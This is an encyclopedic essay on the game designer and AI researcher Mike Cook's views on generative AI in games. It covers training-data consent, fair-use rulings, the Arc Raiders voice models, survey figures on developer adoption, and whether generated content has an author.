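# Mike Cook's views on generative AI in the games industry and creative labour

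## Who Mike Cook is and what generative AI means in games

Mike Cook is a British game designer and artificial-intelligence researcher who builds software that invents games. They teach at King's College London and write, for academics and for players, about how the games industry is adopting generative AI. Generative AI systems use machine learning to learn from existing work and produce text, images, sound, video or code, usually from a written request. Cook objects that the best-known systems learned from people's work without permission, and doubts that letting them make creative decisions leads to interesting games. Cook also worries about how the technology affects developers' jobs, and thinks researchers who build AI for games share responsibility for how companies use it.

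As a computing undergraduate at Imperial College London, Cook wanted to write about games and worked as a freelance games reporter, with computing as a back-up plan, they recall in King's College London's *Meet*, a staff profile. Then an academic who built art-making software wondered aloud whether AI could design video games, and Cook has worked on that question since 2011. They received a doctorate from Imperial in 2015 and, in 2018, a Royal Academy of Engineering fellowship to bring automated game design (research on software that invents games or parts of games) to the scale of the industry, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Mike Cook*. Cook moved to King's in September 2022. King's College London's *Michael Cook* lists four game-designing systems they made: ANGELINA, Puck, Bluecap and Pixie. In November 2025 Cook (2025) announced a paper on Pixie, which generates new game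 mechanics inside Unity, a widely used tool for building games. Their social media profile from that month has the line "No, not that kind of AI" after introducing them as an AI researcher.

Cook has addressed this criticism to both researchers and people who read about PC games. In *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*, Cook (2021) told fellow researchers that their field's new money and influence brought responsibilities. Three years later, Cook wrote "Electric Nightmares", a four-part series for the PC games website Rock Paper Shotgun. In the first article, *To understand the future of generative AI, we need better language*, Cook says their main problem used to be people underestimating AI, and is now people overestimating it.

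### ANGELINA

Cook's best-known program is ANGELINA, a joke acronym for "A Novel Game-Evolving Lab-rat I've Named ANGELINA". One of its several versions picked a story from the *Guardian*'s website and themed a platform game around it, so a photograph of Boris Johnson might appear during play. A later version could take any word or phrase as its theme, which made it eligible for game jams, contests in which people build a game in two or three days around a common theme.

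Cook, Colton and Gow (2014) describe that version in *Automating Game Design In Three Dimensions*. Given a phrase, the program picked out the rarest noun as a theme. It then used a word-association database to expand the theme to about thirty related words ("secret" led to "spy" and "mystery"), and searched online libraries for matching 3D models and sound effects.

ANGELINA produced the design through simulated evolution. It kept four populations of 40 candidates each: level layouts, maps of which scenery went where, starting positions for the player and objects, and sets of rules for how the objects behaved. ANGELINA based some of the scoring on a candidate alone. A layout, for instance, scored well if its ground joined up into one space. For the rest, the program combined the candidate with the best from the other three populations to make a game, then simulated a playthrough. Positions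 scored well if the path from start to exit was long, and rule sets scored well if many of their rules came into effect during play. The program bred the best candidates, with small mutations, for 50 generations.

People made everything this search could combine. Cook's team designed the level tiles by hand and wrote the behaviours, such as wandering at random or killing the player on contact. The program chose and arranged these parts. The 2014 paper describes the goal of such research as "a system which does not help anyone, nor need anyone to help it", though Cook later had doubts about how the team had justified the project.

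In December 2013 ANGELINA entered Ludum Dare, a large online game jam, where the theme was "You Only Get One". Cook and Colton write in *To That Sect and Other Short Games* that this was the first time a piece of software had entered such a contest. They submitted two games. In *To That Sect* the player wanders a red-walled maze, collecting ships and avoiding floating statues, and the researchers stated in the entry that software had made it. They entered the other game, *Stretch Bouquet Point*, under a pseudonym and without that notice. Other entrants' ratings put the labelled game 500th and the unlabelled one 551st out of 780.

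The labelled game ranked higher in every category except humour, and for innovation it came 282nd against 525th, although neither game was innovative. In *The ANGELINA Videogame Design System, Part II*, Cook, Colton and Gow (2016) took this gap as evidence that people were judging a machine more leniently. The comments partly support this, since one reviewer gave the game "a lot of points for innovation" because a program had made it. But the result is only suggestive, because it compares just two games, which had different sounds and scenery, and the organisers never released the individual ratings. In the comments under *To That Sect* by gamesbyangelina (2013), the program's own account, another entrant also wrote that they had rated the game before noticing who made it, and stood by the scores.

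### Rules and examples

Games generated their own content long before generative AI. *Rogue* and *Elite* did it in the 1980s with procedural generation, which means making content such as levels or landscapes using rules written by a designer. *Spelunky*, for example, is a platform game that builds new levels each time someone plays. Its generator lays down tiles in stages, keeping the level playable at each stage, and then adds the decoration. It never has to discard a level, because its rules can't produce an impossible one. *Minecraft* generates each world from a number called a seed, so players can reuse a seed to get the same world again or use a new one to get a world that nobody has seen, including the game's designers.

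Generative AI gets its content from the data it was trained on. In October 2024, Decart and Etched released Oasis, a demo that looks like *Minecraft* and lets the player walk around and mine blocks, but has no map or rules. According to Science News Explores' *AI, make me a video game*, the model behind Oasis learned from millions of hours of video of people playing the real game, and it predicts each new frame from the current frame and the player's action. A player who walks up to a wall and backs away may end up somewhere else, because the program keeps no record of where the player was. Cook called Oasis "a dream of what Minecraft is".

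That weakness is fading. The worlds of Google's Genie 3, which went on sale to subscribers in early 2026, stayed more consistent in the short clips described in PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors*, although journalists at The Verge still saw one demo lose continuity. Oasis still differs from *Minecraft* in where its landscapes come from. *Minecraft* follows rules that its developers wrote for that game, while Oasis draws on patterns in recordings made by people who had no part in making Oasis.

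ANGELINA belongs in the same group as *Spelunky* because it searched among options instead of learning from examples. Science News Explores reports that Cook used only game elements that they had the rights to. That is a little hard to reconcile with the newspaper version, which its makers say searched Google Images and Flickr for pictures of the people and countries in a story. Still, putting a found photograph in a small research game is different from training a commercial model on billions of them.

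### Cook's three pairs of terms

The term "generative AI" covers both a developer's use of it to generate every picture in a game and their use of ChatGPT to tidy up an email. Cook found the term too broad to be useful in an argument, and in the first Rock Paper Shotgun article they proposed three distinctions.

Online systems generate content while someone is playing, and offline systems generate it only during development. Cook borrowed this distinction from research on procedural generation. Online systems are riskier, because developers cannot test every possible output in advance, but they allow stranger and more inventive designs. Big studios may prefer offline systems, whose output they can check before release.

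Visible systems produce things that players notice, such as art or music, while invisible systems produce things that most players never notice, such as networking code or the finance department's monthly report. Cook expected this distinction to matter more as the backlash grew, because developers might feel safer using the tools where nobody would see the result.

Heavy models are trained on vast amounts of data scraped from the internet, while light models are trained on small collections gathered and processed by hand. Cook credits these terms to Younès Rabii, their colleague and student. Heavy models have an unclear legal status and are hard to predict, and some have illegal or disturbing material in their training data. Light models can do well at a specialised task inside a single game.

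Three of Cook's own examples sort as follows.

| System | When it generates | Do players notice? | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure that writes its story as the player types | Online | Visible | Heavy |
| Midjourney portraits in the detective game *The Roottrees Are Dead* | Offline | Visible | Heavy |
| GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, used for networking code | Offline | Invisible | Heavy |

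Cook did not label every example on all three counts, so some of these entries come from applying the definitions. The Copilot entry also varies with the job, because visibility depends more on how a tool is used than on the tool itself. If a programmer uses Copilot to write the code for how a character jumps, every player will feel the result.

The *Roottrees* portraits show what can happen when players can see AI-generated work. Jeremy Johnston made the game for a jam in 2023 and released it for free. Players praised the game but complained about the pictures. Posting as jjohnstongames, Johnston announced a paid remake in *The Roottrees are Dead (But For Real This Time)*, where he acknowledged "ethical problems" with AI art and conceded that some of it distracted from the game. Adventure Game Hotspot reported that the illustrator Henning Ludvigsen redrew all the generated artwork for the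 new version. Players probably wouldn't demand the same for a few hundred lines of generated networking code, because they never see it.

All three examples are heavy, which is typical of the famous tools. Cook forecast that offline, invisible and light systems would be the ones to last, but the article names no light generative model already used in a game. The heavy/light distinction also combines the size of the training data with how it was obtained, though the two can vary separately. Microsoft's Muse is hard to classify because it learned to simulate the battle game *Bleeding Edge* from a large dataset, 500,000 hours of play, but the data came from players who had accepted an agreement that allowed the recording and was not scraped from the web.

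### How many developers use it

The usual figures on adoption come from the Game Developers Conference (GDC), a large industry event that surveys game workers each year. Cook quoted the 2024 survey as finding that 31% of developers used generative AI at work and that 49% of studios did. The studio figure is a mistake. In GDC's *2024 State of the Game Industry* (2024), 31% of respondents said they used the tools themselves and another 18% said that colleagues did. The sum, 49%, is the share of respondents whose workplace uses generative AI. This differs from the share of studios because a studio with forty respondents counts forty times as much as a studio with one.

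GDC's *2025 State of the Game Industry* (2025) and GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) carry the series forward.

| Survey | Respondents | Use it themselves | Used at their workplace | Positive impact | Mixed impact | Negative impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over 3,000 | 31% | 49% | 21% | 57% | 18% |
| 2025 | over 3,000 | 36% | 52% | 13% | 51% | 30% |
| 2026 | over 2,300 | 36% | 52% | 7% | 30% | 52% |

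The adoption figures for 2025 and 2026 are identical, but this doesn't show that adoption has stalled, because GDC redesigned the 2026 survey to include more marketers, executives and investors. GDC warns that reliable year-on-year comparisons won't be possible until 2027. The average also combines very different rates of use at game studios (30% of respondents) and at publishers, support companies and marketing firms (58%).

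People in the 2026 survey who used generative AI mostly used it for office work. Of these users, 81% used it for research or brainstorming, 47% for emails and other daily tasks, and 47% for help with code. Only 19% used it to generate assets such as art, and 5% used it for features that players encounter directly, which is about 7% and 2% of all respondents. The adoption figures therefore largely count uses that players don't see, and they don't show that generative AI has taken over game development.

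GDC's own comparison shows that the share of respondents who see generative AI's impact as negative nearly tripled from 2024 to 2026, from 18% to 52%. This comparison needs some caution because the 2024 survey asked what impact the technology *will* have, while the later ones asked what impact it *is* having, and the mix of respondents also changed. But negative views were already rising between 2024 and 2025, before the survey was redesigned. In 2026, they were most common among the people who make the games: 64% of visual and technical artists, 63% of designers and writers, and 59% of programmers. Executives were less negative, though only 19% of them called the impact positive.

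The reasons developers gave in 2025 overlap a good deal with Cook's. They cited theft of intellectual property, the quality of the output, energy use, bias and regulation. Several also feared for their jobs. They had reason to worry about work in general, since 17% of the 2026 respondents had been laid off in the previous twelve months. But when GDC asked people affected by layoffs for up to three reasons their companies had given, only 6% cited automation or AI, while 43% cited restructuring.

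## Training data, consent and the use of actors' voices

Cook set out their case about training data in 2024, in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Protecting art from generative AI is vital, now and for the future*, the second part of "Electric Nightmares". They ask there whether the whole generative AI boom is "built on stolen labour". The argument has five premises:

1. Models that make art need existing art to learn from.
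2. Companies scraped that art from the internet without the artists' permission.
3. Those companies now profit from it.
4. Courts may not call this theft, because what counts as theft often depends on who has power.
5. If the models damage creative jobs, later artists and later models will have less culture to learn from.

### Why art models need existing art

Some AI systems can make their own training data. Cook's example is OpenAI's bot for *Dota 2*, a competitive battle game. The bot learned one-against-one matches by playing itself repeatedly, and its only feedback was who had won. After each match, it adjusted its internal settings to win more often. This method, called reinforcement learning, works because the game supplies a score.

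There is no rule for scoring art, so a program couldn't improve by doodling at random and checking its score. Companies do use people's ratings of pictures to refine image models, but ratings only help once a model can already draw something worth rating. So developers start with a collection of art that looks like what they want.

Cook says that the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E were trained on millions or billions of images scraped from the web, especially from places like Flickr, Reddit and stock-image databases. One popular dataset, LAION-5B, consists of links and captions for more than five billion images, which whoever trains a model then downloads. Software gathers such datasets with very little filtering, so they are full of copyrighted work, personal information and illegal material.

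The need for existing art doesn't explain why companies took it without asking. Tomo Kihara's *The Game of Possible Lives*, a life simulation unveiled at a Tokyo museum in 2025, gets most of its pixel art from a model trained on the work of artists who had consented and been paid, according to The Buffalo Hive's *Can AI be a partner instead of a predator in video games?*. The game shows that scraping is partly a choice, though one small game in a simple style doesn't prove that anyone could build a general image model this way. In a May 2026 talk summarised in IDEO's *Ethical AI Data* (2026), Wiebke Hutiri argued that AI companies have acknowledged the problem with scraped data for years but still rely heavily on it.

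### Taking work without asking

Greg Rutkowski is an illustrator who has worked on the *Anno* strategy games and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. People share his pictures widely and label them with his name, so the training data for image models included many examples, and users could ask for a new picture in his style. Copyright generally protects particular pictures, not styles, so an imitation may be lawful even if he loses work because of it. The legal argument is mostly about copying his pictures to train the model.

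Writers may object to the use of their work even when the collection isn't enormous. The makers of the text adventure *AI Dungeon* took thousands of choose-your-own-adventure stories from an online community without permission, and many of the writers were disappointed when they found out. The game began as a demo by Nick Walton and became a subscription business run by Latitude. In the last article of the series, Rock Paper Shotgun's *Solving the problems of generative AI is everyone's responsibility*, Cook cites Walton's estimate that Latitude paid OpenAI $200,000 a month to use its models when the game was at its peak. Latitude may not have made much profit after such costs, but both companies were earning money from a game that the writers had unknowingly helped to make.

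Cook accepts that theft is hard to define in games, where borrowing is normal. Critics have accused *Palworld* of copying its monsters and *Fortnite* of copying its dances, and other developers cloned *Ridiculous Fishing* and *Threes*, two games by small independent teams. According to Cook, courts dismissed all the *Fortnite* lawsuits, and the small developers had almost no legal recourse. Cook concludes that deciding what counts as theft is "often more about power than it is about justice". However, an appeals court revived one of the *Fortnite* lawsuits, brought by the choreographer Kyle Hanagami, in 2023, and the two sides later settled.

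Cook doesn't think a court victory for AI companies would answer the complaint. Cook points out that governments have often regulated a technology that broke no existing law, because it let people work around the law in unexpected ways. Court rulings still matter to the argument, since companies rely on the law to defend themselves.

### Fair use in court

The companies' main defence is fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

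In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on training language models on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that the training was fair use but that keeping a central library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both rulings depended on the evidence in each case. A May 2025 report by the US Copyright Office also concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not.

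Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* case. The settlement resolved a claim about pirated copies, and Judge Alsup had already allowed the training itself. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the settlement's approval to July 2026 and overstates its significance by calling it a benchmark for companies that train on unlicensed material.

Rights holders won a clearer victory on 29 September 2026, when a US appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal search tool on material from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The dispute concerned 2,243 headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026),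 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that ROSS had used them for a purpose highly similar to Thomson Reuters' own, to compete directly with it.

How far this helps artists is uncertain. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in those cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A studio that trained a model on an illustrator's pictures so that it could stop hiring the illustrator would closely resemble ROSS. The ruling applies less clearly to a general image model, which has many uses. Not all writers welcome the decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*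 (2026) criticises it as a disservice to fair use.

The case also complicates Cook's point about power. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that ROSS shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. The expense therefore ended the platform five years before the appeals court ruled, much as Cook would predict, but here the company training the AI was the weaker side.

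European courts have also disagreed. In November 2025 the High Court in London mostly rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against the maker of Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its complaint about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain, and the judge held that the finished model was not an infringing copy of the pictures. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. In the US, the basic question was still open on 5 November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

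### Licences and human learning

Companies also say that licensing deals will protect artists in future. Courts may push companies towards such deals. In February 2025, a district court ruled against ROSS without a trial. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the judge held that harm to a *potential* market for AI training data was enough to count against ROSS. Mills reads the appeal decision as a general rule that training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The appeals court summarises its decision more narrowly and stresses direct competition.

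Under a licence, AI companies pay for the work they use, but the fee goes to whoever owns the rights. Game artists usually sign their copyright over to the studio that employs them, so a studio could license years of their drawings to an AI company without asking them or sharing the fee.

Another common reply is that human artists learn from other people's work too. University of Cape Town's *Preface* (2026) asks what it would imply about human art, which has long relied on borrowing, if remixing meant AI could not be creative. That is a fair challenge to anyone who dismisses AI output as derivative. But Cook's complaint here is about permission and damage to livelihoods, so it applies even if the output is original.

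The two California judges disagreed about whether training a model is like teaching a person. Alsup likened the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought this missed the point, because teaching a child doesn't create a product that lets one person turn out countless competing works. Chhabria's answer suits Cook's purposes better, because a model trained on Rutkowski's work can serve millions of customers at once, far more than a young illustrator who studied it could.

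Some people in games would welcome the same technology on different terms. One audio professional told researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre that they would use software trained on their own music to get past writer's block.

### Cultural depletion

In the longer term, Cook worries about where future art will come from. Today's models could learn from decades, even centuries, of human work on the internet. Cook asks what culture there will be to learn from at the end of this century if these models devalue or destabilise the jobs that helped people make that work. Cook thinks games are especially fragile because many of the best ideas came from the fringes, often from people with little money. Cook expects the loss from generative AI to take years to notice and decades to reverse, just as most of a year's games still come out after a round of layoffs.

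This forecast depends on models reducing paid creative work, the loss of pay reducing the amount or variety of new art, and nothing else making up the difference. Cook cites early evidence that generative AI had affected the quality and quantity of freelance work, which supports only the first step. The link between pay and art is weaker, because many people make things without pay, including hobbyists who post their stories online. But a paid job gives someone the years of practice that a large game demands, and hobbyists may not make up for the loss of such jobs.

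Cook also mentions a fear that AI-generated content has spread so widely online that nobody may be able to train a model purely on human work again. That seems too strong, since archives of the web from before the generative AI boom still exist. But those archives will become dated, and a model trained only on them could not learn later styles.

The depletion argument doesn't depend on the charge of theft, because a company could pay for every picture it trained on and still put the next generation of illustrators out of work. It therefore matters how much a performer's or artist's agreement can settle.

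### *Arc Raiders*

*Arc Raiders* became the main test of this in games. Embark Studios, a Swedish developer owned by the publisher Nexon, released the online shooter in October 2025. Embark hired actors to record lines, then used the recordings in a text-to-speech system that could generate new lines in their voices. The actors didn't have to return to the studio, as Briefly's *Arc Raiders Dev Defends Use Of AI Yet Again* explains. The game mixed generated lines with ordinary recorded performances, according to Inverse.

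Embark didn't hide this, but its public statements were confusing. Craig reported in *Embark Studios defends and explains its use of AI in Arc Raiders* that, on the game's page on Steam, the largest PC games shop, Embark said it "may use procedural- and AI-based tools" to help create content and that the result reflected its own team's creativity. Yet the design director, Virgil Watkins, told PCGamesN before launch that the game "in no way uses generative AI whatsoever" and that it used machine learning, or reinforcement learning, the method behind the *Dota 2* bot. His claim may be true of other parts of the game, but a voice model is generative AI in the ordinary sense because it learns from a person's recordings and produces new speech.

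The studio, Embark, said in its defence that it had hired and paid the actors, and that the technology was not meant to replace people. Its chief executive made the second point in *'We don't use AI…to replace people,' claims Arc Raiders CEO*. Nexon's chief executive, Junghun Lee, said that AI was now standard across game development, according to Outlook Respawn's *AI Use in Arc Raiders Draws Industrywide Debate* (2025). In PC Gamer's *Epic Games boss Tim Sweeney wades into the Arc Raiders AI voice*, Sweeney predicted better games instead of fewer jobs. He saw an opportunity for actors, whose voices could guide endless dialogue that responds to each player.

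The actor Neil Newbon, known for *Baldur's Gate 3*, accepted that a studio might not be able to afford full recording at first, but said that Embark should go back to its actors now that *Arc Raiders* was a huge success. Embark did replace some of the generated voices, and FRVR's *Arc Raiders devs deserve “props” for replacing AI voices* (2026) reported in March that Newbon praised it for doing so. The chief executive's reason was that "a real professional actor is better than AI", according to a headline shared by ryujin470 in *ARC Raiders replacing some AI voices*.

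### What a signed agreement settles

In posts on Bluesky in November 2025, Cook argued that such agreements help companies deflect criticism and protect themselves legally, that performers bargain from a weak position, and that the contracts are barely tested.

Embark's experience counts somewhat against the claim about deflecting criticism. Eurogamer gave the game two stars and objected to the voices on ethical as well as artistic grounds, even though Embark had paid its actors. The claim about bargaining is more convincing. An actor can refuse to let a studio model their voice, but the studio can then offer the part to someone who will agree. Embark's actors got new recording work after the game became a hit and a well-known colleague spoke up for them, and an actor in a game that sells badly can't count on either advantage.

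Performers have more leverage when they negotiate together. SAG-AFTRA, the main US union for screen and voice actors, went on strike against major games companies in July 2024 and won a new contract a year later. The European's *The AI clause* reports that companies must now get "explicit consent" and be transparent before they digitally replicate a performer's voice or likeness. Performers can also suspend their consent to new generated material during a strike, so a company can't use their voice models to keep working without them. Members approved the deal with 95.04% of the vote, according to Kumar's *The Ethical Evolution of AI Voice in Gaming (2026)*.

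These terms meet part of Cook's objection, and Cook favours the kind of worker organising that secured them. In *Entrevista com Mike Cook por Marcus Repa*, they said the games industry needs "a lot more worker organisation and protection". But the contract took a year-long strike to get and covers only companies that sign it. An actor working outside it depends on the terms of their own agreement.

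Consent also covers less than it may seem to. Cybernetic Forests' *Context, Consent, and Control* distinguishes being told how someone will use your data from deciding where they may use it and being able to refuse particular uses. An actor who approves a voice model before anyone has written the lines can't know what it will be used to say, and may not know whether it will be used in a sequel or who will own it if the studio is sold. A well-drafted contract can cover all of these questions, but nobody knows how well such clauses will hold up until performers and studios fight over them in court. This supports Cook's point that the contracts are barely tested.

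A contract protects only the people who sign it, however good its terms. Cook's example in the last "Electric Nightmares" article is Motorica, a company that grew out of research at KTH, a university in Stockholm, and was developing a plug-in to animate any 3D character from a written request, such as making an ogre waltz. Motorica was building its own library of motion capture, which is recorded human movement, and would have full rights to train on it and license it to developers, so the complaint about scraping would not apply. But the company also aimed to make "much of the work of a mocap-studio unnecessary". The performers it records can agree to the terms and the fee, but those who would have been hired for later jobs have no contract with Motorica and no say in what it builds.

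## Whether generated work is good enough, and who its author is

Players might dislike generated work even if the studio had paid every artist and performer whose work it trained on. In 2024 Cook argued that generated content often has no author with a coherent point of view, and that the tools are too unreliable to build a game or a business on. Better models might make fewer mistakes, but their output could still lack an author, since dialogue can be fluent without anyone having chosen it.

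### The guiding hand

Cook makes his argument about authorship in *For a best-case scenario future*, the third article in Rock Paper Shotgun's "Electric Nightmares" series. He describes *Spelunky*'s level generator as an extension of designer Derek Yu's sense of how to design levels. *Minecraft*'s landscapes likewise reflect years of refinement by its developers. These designers chose the rules their generators follow, though they haven't seen most of the results. In late 2025 Cook announced a paper on the same theme, *Game Design is Generative Design*, which connects the skills of designing a generator with those of designing a game.

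Much of the guidance in the best-known generative models comes from a mix of sources with no consistent taste. Cook suspects this is why companies that can't point to an author promise a game where players can go anywhere or do anything. That promise makes an author of the player, whom Cook calls "the only human left in the process".

Cook's contrast makes procedural generation look somewhat better than it is. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a player, Felix Nolan, who complained in 2025 about finding "exactly the same cryolab" on planet after planet in one game and called the result procedurally generated slop. So a designer's rules don't guarantee that a place will feel as if someone made it for a reason. Drawing on many sources doesn't guarantee a muddle either, because hundreds of people may work on a large game and its directors can still keep it coherent. It seems to matter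 more whether someone decides what belongs in the game and understands what the system can produce, as Yu did.

### Nvidia's talking characters

At the CES trade show in January 2024, the chip-maker Nvidia showed characters that people could talk to through a microphone, and billed the demo as the future of games. Cook pointed out that the characters' words didn't come from anybody's favourite author. A studio has some authorship if it writes such a character's backstory and instructions, but nobody chooses the lines the player hears.

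Cook compared this with the actors from *Baldur's Gate 3* and *Final Fantasy 16*, whose joking on social media had delighted players in 2023. Cook thought most people would be unsatisfied if they lost that and had to supply the performance themselves. Cook joked that anyone who felt cool enough to write and act the hero would already have staged a one-man *Mass Effect*.

The example shows how attached players get to performers, but it is weaker evidence about minor characters. A game could cast actors as its heroes and use a model for the shopkeepers. A writer who worked on the *Sam & Max* adventure games considers these minor roles in Spectre Collie's *The Only Way To Win*. If a character exists to give the player information, extra dialogue makes that information harder to find. If the character is supposed to be evasive, the player can't be sure that a misleading answer is deliberate.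 And if the character is part of the background, a few well-written lines are enough and cost less. The writer is openly hostile to generative AI and admits to no longer following its progress, but the objection about information doesn't depend on how good the models are. Game dialogue often tells players what to do next, so unlimited dialogue can make a game harder to follow.

### When a writer directs the model

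If a writer plans a story, asks a model for twenty versions of a scene, discards nineteen and rewrites the other line by line, the scene has an author in the ordinary sense, even though the model's training data is still mixed. Cook leaves room for such cases, and thought the problem could be overcome if creators could control and reshape the models.

An experiment Willison ran in August 2026 gives a rough idea of how much direction is needed. He gave two coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code with little supervision) the same prompt, a short premise about thieving raccoons. Claude Fable 5 produced a game about a single raccoon collecting coins and fish in a back yard. GPT-5.6 Sol set its game in a museum, where the player rescues two fellow raccoons so that all three can stack up and break a golden sardine out of its case. Since the premise was the same, the models must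 have supplied most of the design.

Willison made more of the decisions when he later asked for a new map for *Battle Drones*, a strategy game he was making with Claude. He specified rotational symmetry, up to four human players, and computer opponents to fill any empty places. Authorship comes in degrees, and a person who keeps making decisions about a work can have a good deal of it.

But writers can't edit dialogue that a character generates during play, so Cook's complaint is much stronger against Nvidia's characters than against a script that a writer has revised. *Spelunky* also generates its levels during play, but Yu's rules tightly limit what it can produce.

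### Comfort and credibility

Cook judges whether a technology will last by its "comfort" and "credibility", a test that comes from two science policy researchers of the late 1990s. Comfort is how easily people can fit the technology into their lives, and credibility is whether it is good enough for them to want it. In the last Rock Paper Shotgun article, Cook says virtual reality has credibility but little comfort, because the headsets are expensive and tiring and need a lot of empty space. NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that several games companies promoted, had the opposite problem, since shops could have added them fairly easily but hardly any players cared about them.

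Cook thought in 2024 that generative AI had yet to prove dependable. Anyone could start using Midjourney for a few dollars, but a developer couldn't count on the service being affordable, or even existing, a year later. Generative AI also produced inconsistent results, with mistakes that Cook said ranged "from funny to catastrophic".

*AI Dungeon* went wrong on both counts. Walton's original was one of two demos that went viral after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Latitude grew, Walton gave talks around the world, and people hailed the game as the future of the medium. By the time Cook wrote, its Steam reviews were "Mixed". Players complained about poor writing, a system that misinterpreted their input, and a subscription that reserved the best models for those who paid more.

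They also disliked the filters on what they could write and read. Latitude had good reason to add them, since some users had generated violent abuse fantasies and the system tended to write sexual content involving minors, seemingly without being asked. The game was also expensive to run. Every turn of *AI Dungeon* added to Latitude's bill from OpenAI, which peaked at an estimated $200,000 a month, whereas an extra hour of play in an ordinary single-player game costs its maker almost nothing.

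In *Why No AI Games?*, published in March 2026, the game designer Frank Lantz says the game peaked in 2021 and has gradually declined since. He also reports that *Death by AI*, a party game in which a model decides whose character survives, nearly went bankrupt at launch because of its bills for text and voices, and that some of his own prototypes got much worse when their underlying model changed in ways he couldn't control. Max Battcher, a reader who had looked into games that advertise generative AI, commented under the Spectre Collie post that they all limited players to roughly fifteen minutes a day.

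*AI Dungeon* may also have declined because it lost customers to general chatbots. A reader of Lantz's essay observed that people now run their own role-playing games inside ChatGPT. If many of them used to play *AI Dungeon*, more people may want this kind of play than the game's reviews suggest.

### Machine translation

Cook was more torn about translation. Hobbyists have made hundreds of thousands of games, and other games have been abandoned or can only be played through emulation, which means running old software on newer machines. Hardly any of these games would ever get a paid translator, so AI could bring them to new players and help preserve the history of games without taking away a paid job.

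But Cook noted in Rock Paper Shotgun that AI translations often lack cultural understanding and poetry, and that the tools serve threatened languages especially badly. Unpaid fan translation also gives people experience, builds communities and keeps languages alive and changing. However, fans often practise on games that no company would pay to translate. A rough machine version is clearly better than nothing when no volunteer wants the job, but it could discourage willing volunteers from starting, and that loss wouldn't be included in any count of paid work.

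### Muse and Project Genie

Microsoft's Muse, announced in February 2025, generates images of the game *Bleeding Edge*, the controller actions of someone playing it, or both. According to Microsoft's *Muse*, the model was trained on more than a billion images and actions, or over seven years of continuous play. Seven years is about 61,000 hours, so the 500,000 hours given in NYU's *Microsoft’s Muse AI edits video games on the fly* looks about eight times too high.

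Cook explained the research on Muse in a blog post, which Push Square (2025) quotes. Developers could edit a level using things the game already contained, for example by adding a jump pad. Muse then generated predicted footage of someone playing from there. *Microsoft wants to use generative AI tool to help make video games*, by Kowatek, reports that Muse couldn't invent new concepts and that Cook said it was unclear whether training on other games would change that.

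Muse's researchers had worked to keep its images consistent, so that an object added by a designer would stay in place. Cook replied that a tool that runs the real game does not have this problem. In an interview quoted in Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Microsoft touts generative AI model for recreating video game visuals*, Cook said Muse was "solving problems that generative AI has itself introduced".

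Cook was harsher about Phil Spencer, then head of Xbox, who suggested that a model could learn old games from footage and make them playable on any device. Cook called this idea "idiotic". Recordings don't contain everything in a game or everything players might do, and Cook said there was no way to measure what a model had captured. They did accept that such a model might be "a nice curio on the side of a real preservation process", as GameFromScratch's *Microsoft MUSE* reports.

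Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, was more impressed by Muse than Cook was. He called it "essentially a neural game engine", said its coherence over time was unprecedented, and could see developers using such models. But he agreed with Cook about the limits of recordings, warning in NYU's *Are AI-generated video games really on the horizon?* that simulations generally stop behaving well "if you move far beyond what's been recorded".

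AI did start helping with game preservation by a different method. In October 2026 Willison shared the developer Popcar's account of a boom in AI-powered decompilation, which turns a finished program back into code that people can read and adapt. Enthusiasts were using it to run old games on new hardware. They worked from the original program, which avoids Cook's objection about what footage leaves out.

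Google's Project Genie comes closer to the dream of endless worlds. Google opened the prototype to US subscribers on 29 January (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Users describe a place and a character, then explore the resulting world. At launch it cost $250 a month, according to Gizmodo, and each session lasted at most 60 seconds. The controls could be inconsistent and users could save only a video, according to Road to VR's *Google’s Project Genie Makes Real-time Explorable Virtual Worlds*, so a developer had no level to take away and edit.

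Those were the limits of an early prototype, and Google may remove them. But Lantz argued that even a stable Genie 3 world would look like a clunkier version of an ordinary video game, a prospect he found "kind of boring".

### Games made with AI and games made of it

Lantz had once expected the strangeness of generative models to lead to new kinds of play. In 2024, Cook similarly recommended that designers use AI's oddness instead of making it as human as possible. The example was *iNNk*, a game in which one player draws a word and teammates try to guess it before an AI does. Players scribbled over their drawings and used visual jokes to fool the AI.

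After years of experiments and commercial projects, Lantz concluded that he had been wrong. He thought running costs and players' hostility to generative AI partly explained the shortage of good AI games, but that the main reason was that the models themselves aren't much fun. In his account, fun comes from simple, predictable rules that combine in surprising ways, as with a stick or a ball. *iNNk* fits that account quite well, because its AI is an opponent inside a small game with fixed rules.

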